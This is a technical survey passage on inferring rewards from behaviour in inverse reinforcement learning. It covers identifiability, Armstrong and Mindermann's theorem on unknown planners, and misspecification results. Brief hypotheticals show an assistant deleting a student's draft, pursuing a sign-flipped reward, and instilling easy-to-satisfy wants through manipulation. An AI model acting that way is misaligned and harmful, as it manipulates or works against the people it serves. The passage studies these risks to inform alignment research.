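With the limits of −1 and 1 used earlier, and the penalty applied to all four numbers, the rule maximises 2c − a − d − λ(|a| + |b| + |c| + |d|). Now b must be 0, since it adds nothing to the lead. For λ = 0.5 the answer is (−1, 0, 1, −1). For λ = 1.5 it is (0, 0, 1, 0), and for any λ above 2 it is zero everywhere. The agent's behaviour doesn't determine which λ to use.

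Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose rewards may change over time. The ambiguity is much worse in this case because every moment can have its own reward. Following Occam's razor, the researchers look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their method works backwards from the deadline, extending each stretch of constant reward as far back as it fits the behaviour before starting another. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes and that the computing time stays manageable.

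The assumption of few changes is useful because every step within a stretch of constant reward is another observation of the same reward, as in the deadline case. But if the agent changed its mind more often than is needed to explain its behavior, the method will give the wrong history.

Shehab and colleagues also look for rewards that are weighted sums of as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance. Mathematically, this means finding a matrix of the lowest rank, and they use an approximation that a computer can solve efficiently. When the features are known, Rolland and colleagues show that using fewer of them makes the weights easier to identify. (A preference for simplicity runs into more trouble when it has to choose a planner as well, which is part of the fourth view.)

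### A convention is not evidence

In Rabin's scheme, the rule allowing only squares works perfectly, but only because the sender has agreed to it and follows it. If the sender didn't know the rule and sent 20, the receiver would still answer 64, with no sign of an error. An agent whose reward someone is trying to infer has usually made no such agreement, and its reward for staying needn't be zero.

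Every convention reproduces the observed behaviour in the original environment, so the mistake shows only when the conditions change. The table gives the predictions for a discount rate of 0, all based on the same behaviour at a rate of 0.5.

| Convention | Inferred reward | Goes at A and stays at B, at rate 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying earns 0 | (0, 2, 0, −2) | 88% of the time |
| Rewards in each state add up to 0 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 73% of the time |
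| Going earns 0 | (−2/3, 0, 2/3, 0) | 66% of the time |
| Rewards depend only on the state | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 50% of the time |

An agent with R would do so 73% of the time, so one of the conventions happens to be right, but the behaviour at 0.5 doesn't show which one.

The econometricians reply that many predictions don't depend on the convention, and that one can work out in advance which ones. Differences between the scores of two policies don't depend on it, as explained under the first view, provided that the dynamics and the discount rate stay the same. Van der Laan and colleagues show that predictions about what the agent will do if some of its options are removed don't depend on it either. In the small world, if staying at B is banned, a noisily rational agent with β = 1 will go at A 66% of the time under every reward in the table, and under R and R′. Real cases of this kind include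 a clinic dropping a treatment from its list and a website removing a button. Predictions for a different discount rate or different dynamics can depend on the convention, which is the same failure of transfer that was a problem for the second view.

The convention has to be true for those predictions, and sometimes there is reason to think it is. In a well-known economic model of when to replace bus engines, the fixed reward is the cost of a new engine, which is part of the model from the start. Van der Laan and colleagues also allow the fixed values to come from separate data, such as a sample in which someone recorded the rewards. The observer then uses information that the behaviour didn't contain, as a receiver does when recognising the one root that spells an English sentence.

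## Fourth view: the problem is harder, because the planner is unknown

A receiver who recognises one root as English already knows that the sender squared the message. In the theorems behind the first three views, the observer likewise already knows the agent's planner. On the fourth view, the observer of a real person has to infer the planner as well as the reward.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still loses sleep and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumed that the student cares far too much about the short term might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant that acted on that conclusion might delete the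 draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

In 2015 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, posed a simplified version of the problem in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and thought it was still wide open. To do better than the person, a machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". He grants that a simple model of mistakes has been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be enough for designing a city.

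### Two hidden inputs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalized this worry and proved theorems about it. They write the planner as a function p that maps a reward R to p(R), the policy of a person with that planner and reward. The observer knows the environment and the complete policy π, and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π, which they call compatible with π. For simplicity, policies are deterministic and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

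Take a person in the small world who always goes at A and always stays at B. Suppose this person plans perfectly at a discount rate of 0.5 and the true reward is now L = (0, −0.5, 1, 0). The person dislikes the trip from A but likes staying at B enough to make it.

This behaviour ruled out some rewards when the planner was known to be perfect, but it rules out none when the planner is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner turns R into π. One such planner p ignores the reward and always produces π, so p(R) = π for every R. The second half of the theorem is that every planner capable of producing π does so for some reward, which is true by the definition of "capable". So the observer can exclude only planners that could never produce the observed behaviour.

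Nobody believes that people ignore their own wants entirely, but ruling this out takes an extra assumption about planners, which no amount of behaviour could supply. The two call their own proof trivial, and it may look like a cheat because it does not make that assumption.

The remedies from the third view don't help here. A second discount rate narrowed the candidates because the observer assumed that both people planned in the same known way. But a planner that ignores rewards can produce one policy at the first discount rate and any other policy at the second. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore count ambiguity about the planner as a third kind, worse than Amin and Singh's representational and experimental kinds. They also see it as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

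### Five explanations of one policy

Some of the compatible pairs are degenerate, meaning that either the planner or the reward accounts for all the behavior and the other is trivial. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three such pairs. The table lists them for the small world, between the true pair and its negative.

| Planner | Reward | Why the person goes at A and stays at B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | (0, −0.5, 1, 0) | Staying at B is worth an unpleasant trip |
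| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | (0, 1, 1, 0) | Whatever the person does is what the person likes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | (0, −1, −1, 0) | Whatever the person does is what the person dislikes |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | (0, 0, 0, 0) | The person just acts this way and wants nothing |
| Perfectly bad: plans for the lowest total score | (0, 0.5, −1, 0) | The person hates staying at B and always manages to end up there |

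The greedy planner's reward gives 1 to every action the person takes and 0 to all others. Like the log-policy reward from the first view, it only restates the behaviour. In this world it happens to equal R, the true reward in the earlier examples.

The last row comes from negating both the planner and the reward in the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its negative. Applying −p to −R gives p(R) because the two minus signs cancel, as in (−m)² = m².

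A receiver who picks 57, the negative of 20 modulo 77, has the wrong message, but will probably notice the mistake if the message was text. An assistant that gets the sign of a reward wrong will pursue the opposite of what the person wants. If it believed the last row and tried to help, it would maximise (0, 0.5, −1, 0), which it can do by moving the person back and forth between A and B forever. Starting from A, this scores −0.67 under the true reward L, the lowest score any policy can get, while the person's own behaviour scored 0.5.

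### Half of the worst possible loss

An assistant that can't tell which reward is right might still look for a cautious policy that does tolerably under all of them. A result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) limits how well this can work. The paper studies agents that observe their rewards through a faulty sensor, and Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to people who act on their rewards through a faulty planner.

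The regret of a policy is how far its score falls short of the best possible score. For some reward R, let M be the best score any policy can get and m the worst. A policy that scores V under R scores −V under −R, where the best possible score is −m. Its regret is therefore M − V under R and V − m under −R. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. If R is the reward for which M − m is largest, then M − m is the largest regret any policy can have under any reward, and every policy has at least half that regret under either R or −R.

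In the small world, under the reward (−1, 1, 1, −1), a person who starts at A scores 2 by going to B and staying there, and −2 by never leaving A, so the largest regret is 4. An assistant that takes the person to B and stays there has a regret of 0 under this reward and 4 under its negative. An assistant that chooses between the two plans by tossing a coin scores 0 on average under either reward, so its expected regret is 2 under both, which is the lowest any policy can guarantee.

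Everitt and colleagues illustrate their version with a household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The robot can't tell whether this reading or the one for baking cakes is false, so it may be choosing wrongly whether it stays in the shower or bakes cakes. They don't find this surprising, since a sensor that can fail in any way has no connection with the true reward. For their positive results, they assume that the designers can vouch for the readings in some states, such as those in the laboratory, and that the readings are faulty in only a limited number of other states.

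### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, as Occam's razor advises, doesn't rule out planners that ignore their rewards, even though such planners look contrived. The same preference usually overcomes other impossibility results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument for Proposition 7 goes as follows.

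1. Take the shortest program for any pair (p, R) compatible with the policy.
2. Add an instruction to apply p to R. The program now produces the policy π.
3. Add an instruction to wrap π in a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and do π" together with a reward of zero.

The added instructions are short, and their length doesn't depend on how complicated the person is. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. For Proposition 8, the only added instruction is to negate both halves, so a pair and its negative have nearly the same length.

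Both propositions depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the propositions to "reasonable" languages. They call a language c-reasonable if the wrapping and negating operations add at most c to the length of a program, and reasonable if c is intuitively small enough. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since a greedy planner needs little more than a loop that finds the largest number in a list. But what makes a language reasonable in general is an old open problem.

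In a short talk on the paper, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be things like "humans are fully rational", meaning that every decision people make in their lives is the best one possible. This explanation is the greedy pair in the table.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. If the observer also counts running time, the indifferent planner still runs about as fast as the policy itself, because it doesn't need to use its reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity leaves the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the greedy pair. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a planner that ignores the reward in some states and is greedy in the others.

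### The step that remains a conjecture

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are close in length to the shortest pair, but not that they are shorter than the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgements about what the person wants and where the person goes wrong. Small differences in length matter because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so a pair 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely. If the sensible pair were the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour, as it might be if brains contained a planner and a reward as separate parts, the prior could still heavily favour it over the three degenerate ones.

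Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is well above the minimum. Proving this would require a formal definition of "sensible", which they say would probably already solve the whole problem. They offer three kinds of evidence instead of a proof.

The first piece of evidence is how much detail a full account of human bias needs. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify the size of this error for each person and each purchase, including why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The greedy pair specifies no errors, because it treats every choice as correct. This evidence seems weaker than it first looks, because any program that reproduces the behaviour has to contain the effect of the digits on prices. The sensible pair adds the judgment that paying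 more because of a number is a mistake, while paying more for better chocolate isn't.

The second kind of evidence is disagreement about such verdicts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This evidence bears more directly on the conjecture, because if thoughtful judges divide the same behaviour differently, settling on one division takes information that isn't in the behaviour. The disagreements don't show how many bits it takes.

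Last, people have looked for thousands of years for a simple rule for inferring what someone wants from what they do, without success. The most explicit attempt is economists' idea of revealed preference, that people want what they choose. This is often a fair approximation, but taken literally it implies that people wanted all of their failures.

One could object that the same wrapping trick would undermine physics. A "law" that lists every event, applied to an empty universe, is only slightly more complex than the shortest real theory, yet physicists haven't given up on simple theories. Part of the answer is that the two cases have different requirements. All compatible pairs predict a person's behavior equally well, so only someone who wants to serve the person's aims while correcting their mistakes has to separate the planner from the reward.

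Proposition 8 is the firmest part of the argument because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. A program that looks for the highest score is the same length as one that looks for the lowest, and a list of likes is the same length as that list with the signs changed. So even if the sensible pair turned out to be among the shortest, simplicity alone would give almost no reason to prefer it to its negative.

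### The one-time pad

Rabin's function is public, so an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could narrow the message down to four candidates. An observer who doesn't know the planner is like an eavesdropper who doesn't know which function the sender used. This is closer to the one-time pad, a cipher in which sender and receiver share a secret random key and use it once. Armstrong and Mindermann don't make this comparison, but the mathematics is nearly the same.

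Suppose the key is a random number from 0 to 76, and the sender adds it to the message modulo 77. With the message 20 and the key 31, the ciphertext is 51. The message 13 with the key 38 also gives 51, as does the message 57 with the key 71. For every message, exactly one key gives 51, and all the keys were equally likely, so an eavesdropper who sees 51 learns nothing about the message. Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy.

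Theorem 1 is the same statement with rewards in place of messages and planners in place of keys. An analogue of perfect secrecy also holds if the observer knows nothing about planners. The small world has four deterministic policies. If the planner assigns one of them to each reward at random, every reward has a 1/4 probability of leading to the policy the observer saw, so seeing it doesn't make any reward more or less likely.

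The cipher is secure because someone chose the key at random. An eavesdropper who learned that the sender only uses keys below 10 could conclude from a ciphertext of 51 that the message was between 42 and 51. Human planners aren't chosen at random, so an observer with well-founded expectations about them can narrow down the reward in a similar way.

Suppose the observer considers only two rewards, L and −L, and initially thinks them equally likely. The observer has good reason to believe that 90% of people plan for the highest score and 10% for the lowest. Someone who goes at A and stays at B is then either planning for the highest score under L or for the lowest under −L, and the probability of L is 90%. This figure comes entirely from the assumption about planners. Watching the person in more environments would leave it at 90%, because both pairs of planner and reward lead to the same actions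 everywhere.

### What people assume about each other

One objection is that people infer each other's aims all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this. Since their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, they infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that nobody learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, which might be about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They propose looking for the smallest set of assumptions that would let a machine infer the rest from data.

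Agreement shows that people share assumptions, but not that the assumptions are right. Two eavesdroppers who make the same wrong guess about a key will agree on the same wrong message. (Whether there is a settled reward to be wrong about is a separate dispute.)

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem. Answers are actions too, so the complete policy already includes what the person would say to any question. Someone still has to decide whether the person is being honest and knows what they want.

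Normative assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose someone sees a manipulative advertisement and buys the product. This behaviour fits the reading that the person plans well and the advertisement made them want the product, but it also fits the reading that the advertisement overrode their planner without changing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show why an assistant that gives the first reading even a small probability could be dangerous. If it can choose which new want to instil, it may pick one that is very easy to satisfy, and the gain can outweigh the small probability that the reading is correct.

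### Learning the planner from known rewards

A one-time pad is secure only if the sender never reuses a key. Suppose the sender uses the key 31 again for the message 32, which gives the ciphertext 63. An eavesdropper who learns from another source that the first message was 20 can subtract it from the first ciphertext, 51, to get the key and then read the second message.

Shah and colleagues tried the equivalent for planners in 2019. If a person plans the same way across many similar tasks, and the observer knows the rewards in some of them, the observer can use those tasks to learn how the person plans and then infer the rewards in the others. The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Some planned perfectly. Others gave in to temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged their chances of slipping. Each type also had a version that made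 random mistakes. A neural network represented the unknown planner. In the main version, it learned from 7,000 policies with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more.

A second version worked without any known rewards. The network first learned to imitate an optimal planner in simulated tasks, then adjusted its planner and its estimates of the rewards together to fit the demonstrators' behavior. The table shows the score an optimal planner achieved using the inferred rewards, as a share of the best possible score, averaged over the twelve kinds of demonstrator.

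| Method | Share of best possible score |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfect demonstrator | 67% |
| Assume a noisily rational demonstrator | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. The method had nothing to keep the planner near sensible behaviour, and the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Yet it was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do when the walls of the grid moved. For the perfect demonstrator, it got 72% of actions right, against 64% for the next best method. So predicting well is no evidence that an observer has found the right reward.

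Even so, Shah and colleagues were disappointed with the learned planners. The network was only an approximate planner, and with a perfect demonstrator it led to about 87% of the best score, while an exact perfect planner led to 98%. They concluded that this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results favor learning more than that conclusion suggests, since the exact planner led to only 9% when a demonstrator was noisily rational and 72% on average. They suggested combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases. None of the demonstrators was a real person, and Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people have the same biases in every task.

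The method has since worked on people in at least one narrow setting. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which economists took the reward as known, with 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on what the servers might believe, the economists could infer from where the players served how they thought each direction would affect their chances. The rules of tennis supply the reward, but in most of life somebody has to say what the person wanted in the training tasks, which is again a normative assumption, though often an easy one to accept.

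### Assuming less about the planner

More recent work mostly tries to assume less about planners. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) still lists knowledge of the true relationship between policy and reward as a requirement for inference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces a full model of the planner with a stated limit on how badly each demonstrator performs, and keeps every reward consistent with that limit.

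In the small world, an observer might assume that the person's policy never falls more than 1 short of the best score. This rules out the reversed reward (0, 0.5, −1, 0), under which staying at B falls 2.33 short. It doesn't rule out the same reward divided by three, (0, 0.17, −0.33, 0), which describes the same aims in smaller units. The limit is useful only if the observer also knows the scale of the rewards, and the observer can't learn from the behaviour how large the limit should be.

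How much an observer can infer depends on how much they assume about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner who is still finding out how to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, they can infer the learner's preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing more about the learner's preferences. An observer who assumes that the learner is noisily rational can bound the error in the inferred reward, and the bound depends on how often the learner visited each state.

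Unknown beliefs cause similar trouble in economics. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who choose how much attention to give their options before deciding. Its results for identifying one part of their utility (economists' word for reward) from their choices rely on information about their prior beliefs. When those beliefs are completely unknown and unrestricted, the economists were unable to show that choices identify that part, though they didn't prove it impossible.

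Biases can even help an observer who knows about them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole to stay safe, whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, and so reveals nothing about which reward is larger. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Skalse and Abate expect psychology and machine learning to make models of planners more accurate but never free of error, so it matters how much harm a small error does.

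### Looking inside the planner

Data about how a person reaches a decision can sometimes distinguish explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses to only one possible holding, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that his hand is better. In this situation the two rewards are exact negatives of each other, yet both lead her to call.

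If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to find the reason for her choice. The program might estimate her chances from the cards and call if they are above one half, or estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call if they are below one half. Both versions make the same choice here, but for opposite reasons.

This works only if a variable called "probability of winning" represents the probability of winning. Labels in a program may be misleading, but a brain has no labels at all, so an observer who looked inside Alice's head would first have to work out what its parts represent.

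## First point of dispute: how far a slightly wrong planner misleads

Anyone who infers a real person's reward will get some details of the planner wrong. The first three views rest on theorems that assume the planner is exactly right, so they are useful in practice only if a small error in the planner leads to a small error in the inferred reward. If a small error can instead make the inferred reward wildly wrong, the fourth view is right that the planner is the main problem, even for an observer whose sensible assumptions keep Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem from applying.

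Rabin's receiver never faces this question, because the function is public and exact. Anyone can check a candidate by squaring it modulo 77. For example, 20² leaves 15 and 19² leaves 53. Even a small error in the function would break decryption, since someone who misremembers the key as 78 will find that 15 has no square root. An observer inferring a reward has to assume a planner, and running the inferred reward through that planner reproduces the observed behaviour whether or not the assumption is true.

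### A wrong discount rate

Suppose an agent has the reward R′ = (0, −1, 3, 4), is noisily rational with β = 1, and plans at a discount rate of 0.5. As before, it goes at A and stays at B 73.1% of the time. The observer gets everything right except the discount rate, which they assume is 0.

At a rate of 0, 73.1% means a gap of 1 in immediate reward, so the observer concludes that going at A gives 1 more than staying, and that staying at B gives 1 more than going. Both conclusions have the wrong sign, because going at A actually gives 1 less (−1 against 0), and so does staying at B (3 against 4). The agent makes the trip for later reward, and the observer mistakes this for enjoyment of the trip.

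If the observer then made the agent's last move before a deadline, when only the immediate reward counts, they would choose wrongly in both states.

Confusing 0.5 with 0 is a crude mistake, so this example doesn't settle whether small errors matter.

### What each planner tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, precisely defined what it means to tolerate an error. Let f be the planner the observer assumes and g the person's real one. A person with reward R₂ behaves as g(R₂), and the observer picks a reward R₁ that explains this behaviour, so f(R₁) = g(R₂). The planner f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold.

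1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
3. Any two rewards that f turns into the same policy are equivalent.
4. f and g are different planners.

The first condition is the important one. The second ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that the assumed planner makes impossible, and the third ensures that the observer would succeed if the assumption were true. Two rewards can be "equivalent" in the sense that they have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the results for the three standard planners when the environment and discount rate are correctly specified.

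| Assumed planner | Best policies come out right if | Whole ranking comes out right if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | the assumption is exactly true | never, apart from trivial environments |
| Noisily rational | the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | the person is noisily rational, with any β |
| Bonus for unpredictability | (no simple description) | the person has the same planner, with any weight on the bonus |

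The noisily rational planner performs best. Suppose a person with R = (0, 1, 1, 0) goes at A 90% of the time and stays at B only 60% of the time, perhaps because B is distracting. No noisily rational agent with R would do this. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers gaps of about 2.2 at A and 0.4 at B instead of 1 and 1, but still correctly concludes that the best policy is to go at A and stay at B.

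The observer does rank the other policies wrongly. Under R, never moving and always moving have the same average score if the agent is equally likely to start in either state. The observer will think always moving is better because they have overestimated how bad it is to stay at A.

These results support the second view, since someone who only wants the best policy for the same environment doesn't need an accurate model of the person's mistakes. But this holds if and only if the person's most frequent action is the best one in every state, for every reward they might have. People with a systematic bias, like the student who keeps underestimating a deadline, don't meet this condition.

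If an observer assumes the planner is perfect, any error in that assumption can mislead, because a perfect planner's policy shows exactly which actions are best. Any other planner's policy must show a different set of actions for at least one reward, and the observer will then be wrong about which actions are best.

### Nearly right is not enough

None of the three planners tolerates a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics under either meaning of "equivalent". In 2022 Skalse and Abate supposed that assumed values close to the real ones would at least lead to an inferred reward similar to the true one, but they left the question for later. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reported that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

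Skalse and Abate measure the size of an error by the distance introduced under the second view, which is 0 for rewards that rank all policies the same way and 1 for exact opposites. A planner is ε-robust if the inferred reward is never further than ε from the true one and the other three conditions still hold. In their longer account of the theory, they state the two main results as follows.

- Take any planner whose policy doesn't change under shaping at its own discount rate, and any environment where actions make some difference to where the agent goes. If the assumed and real discount rates differ at all, the assumed planner is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.
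- Take any planner whose policy doesn't change under redistribution. If the assumed and real dynamics differ anywhere, the assumed planner is again not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

All three standard planners meet both descriptions. The results hold for any discount rate or dynamics used to compare the two rewards. A distance of 0.5 is so large that a guarantee of staying within it would be of very little use.

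The small world shows why the discount result is true. Suppose the real discount rate is 0.5 and the observer assumes 0.49. One agent has R and another has R″ = (0, −99, 101, 200), which is R after shaping with a potential of −200 at B. Both agents go at A and stay at B 73.1% of the time, so the observer infers the same reward for both. But at a rate of 0.49, R″ differs only by shaping from (0, −1, −1, 0), which is R with its signs reversed. Whatever reward the observer infers must therefore be at least 0.5 from either R or R″.

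This comparison uses the observer's rate. One could object that the agent's own rate matters instead, and at 0.5 the two agents want the same things. The problem then lies in the observer's candidate set, because R and (0, 99, −101, −200) both explain the behaviour at 0.49 but are opposites at 0.5. An observer who happens to choose R will do no harm, but one who chooses the other reward will advise the agent to stay at A and leave B.

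So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a sensible observer will usually go wrong. An observer who preferred small numbers would have picked R here.

### Can sensible restrictions rescue the observer?

According to Skalse and Abate, the problem arises for ordinary rewards as well as bizarre ones such as R″. Every reward shares its behaviour with another that would produce different behaviour if the discount rate or the dynamics changed. Assumptions about the true reward therefore don't help unless the observer also restricts the candidates.

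As under the second view, barring rewards that depend on the next state removes the proof of failure for wrong dynamics. Allowing reward on only one transition also rules out shaping, but this helps little because the discount rate then no longer affects which policies are best. Removing a proof of failure also doesn't show that inference will succeed.

A third result concerns small errors in the policy itself, which arise whenever an observer estimates probabilities from a finite recording. For any planner that responds continuously to changes in the reward, even an arbitrarily small error in the policy can make the inferred reward almost the exact opposite of the true one. The proof uses agents that are nearly indifferent between their options. With β = 1, an agent with reward 0.001 × R goes at A 50.025% of the time, and one with −0.001 × R goes 49.975% of the time. An observer whose estimate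 is off by 0.05 percentage points can mistake one for the other.

Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't remove this problem, because shaping can make a faint reward large. Adding the shaping term (0, −2, 2, 4) to those two faint rewards gives (0, −1.999, 2.001, 4) and (0, −2.001, 1.999, 4). These differ by at most 0.002 in any entry, yet they rank the policies in opposite orders.

This result seems less worrying than the other two. The distance scales every reward to the same strength before comparing, so it counts the reversal as a complete failure. But in its own units, an agent with reward 0.001 × R loses only 0.002 under the worst policy from A, and an observer who knows β can tell from the near-even split that the agent has only a weak preference. The errors from a wrong discount rate don't shrink in this way, since R and R″ both produce a clear 73.1%.

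### A more hopeful theorem

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also start with a negative result. They consider tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, and an observer who picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. For any recording and any assumed planner, they construct a real planner, arbitrarily close to the assumed one, under which the recorded actions are the most likely ones. The squared distance between the inferred reward and the true one is still more than half the largest possible.

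Hong and colleagues' example changes the person's behaviour only in a very narrow band around each recorded action. A person with one particular kind of reward is a billion times more drawn to the actions in those bands. If the bands are narrow enough, the policy as a whole hardly changes, but all the data lie inside them. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, and it's hard to disagree.

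They then prove a positive result. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward's parameters, which means that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount c in every direction. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises must not become more attractive again later. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies.

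Divergence here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving it halves the limit on the squared error, so work on better planners steadily lowers that limit.

Hong and colleagues also work out how much divergence a wrong discount rate can cause for the planner with the unpredictability bonus. If the real and assumed rates are γ* and γ̃, there are |A| actions and no reward is larger than M in size, the divergence is at most

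2|A|M × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

In the small world, with rates of 0.5 and 0.49 and rewards no larger than 1, this limit is about 0.16. Reversing 73.1% to 26.9% in both states would require a divergence of 0.46, so the slip can't reverse the agent's behaviour for rewards of that size. For R″, whose largest entry is 200, the limit is about 31, which is too large to rule anything out.

So this formula doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate. A small error in the discount rate does little harm when rewards are small, but it can do any amount of harm when large rewards nearly cancel.

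Besides small numbers, the theorem about the reward itself needs strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of the probability to curve downwards in every direction. Shaping leaves every action's probability unchanged, so the logarithm is flat in that direction, and the assumption fails whenever the observer allows every possible reward in the small world. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits best and treat ambiguity as a separate issue. Skalse and Abate object to this and call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition". They also point out that ordinary distance between parameters doesn't reliably show whether two rewards recommend the same behaviour, as the two nearly identical rewards above illustrate.

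Hong and colleagues list most of these limits themselves. They give a simple navigation task that violates the assumption and warn that someone who relied on the theorem there could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it. They also don't promise good performance in a new environment, because some environments magnify small differences between rewards.

### Experiments with simulated demonstrators

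The experiments are older than most of this theory. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with known biases in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The simulated people overrated their control over chance, were too optimistic or pessimistic, felt losses more than gains, cared only about the best moment, or were short-sighted in one of several ways. The observer saw up to 30 steps and updated the probability of each of 64 possible rewards by Bayes' rule, so approximation could not have caused the errors.

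When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, the true reward could end up with a lower probability than it had before the observer saw any behaviour. Which bias the person had mattered much less, as long as the observer knew the bias. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see the distant one, and the observer infers that the distant one isn't much better.

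A driving simulation with four possible rewards gives an idea of how much knowing the correct planner helps. When the observer knew that the driver looked only three steps ahead, the typical probability given to the true reward rose from 25% to 50%. With a driver who looked seven steps ahead, the probability stayed at 25%, because this driver merged in much the same way whatever the reward.

The same experiments also support the optimists. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount rate and a fixed planning horizon, did better than one who ignored short-sightedness altogether. These moderate errors in the planner caused moderate errors in the reward. But the experiments had only three unknown numbers, each taking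 one of four values, so rewards like R″ were not among the possibilities.

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had, a problem studied in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). Suppose the door out of B is locked and the observer doesn't know it. The person stays at B every time, so the observer infers a strong liking for B, even if the person is desperate to leave. Skalse and Abate cite the study to show that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic. They also recommend more work like the algorithm that Viano and colleagues designed in 2021 to be less sensitive to wrong dynamics.

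### A test with ten people

Hong and colleagues tested their theorem on grids and on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. On the grids, the unknown was the size of the reward at a distant goal. Stopping at a nearer place gave a reward of 1, there was lava to avoid, and moves went astray 30% of the time. Simulated players either underestimated this risk or were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the pad, and the simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or hadn't finished learning the game. In every case, the error in the inferred reward was small when the assumed policy was close to the real one.

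Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander with simplified controls. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. Their assumed planner was a mixture of this program and a near-perfect player, and they gradually increased the program's share. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the share rose, and small errors in the planner never suddenly produced a terrible answer.

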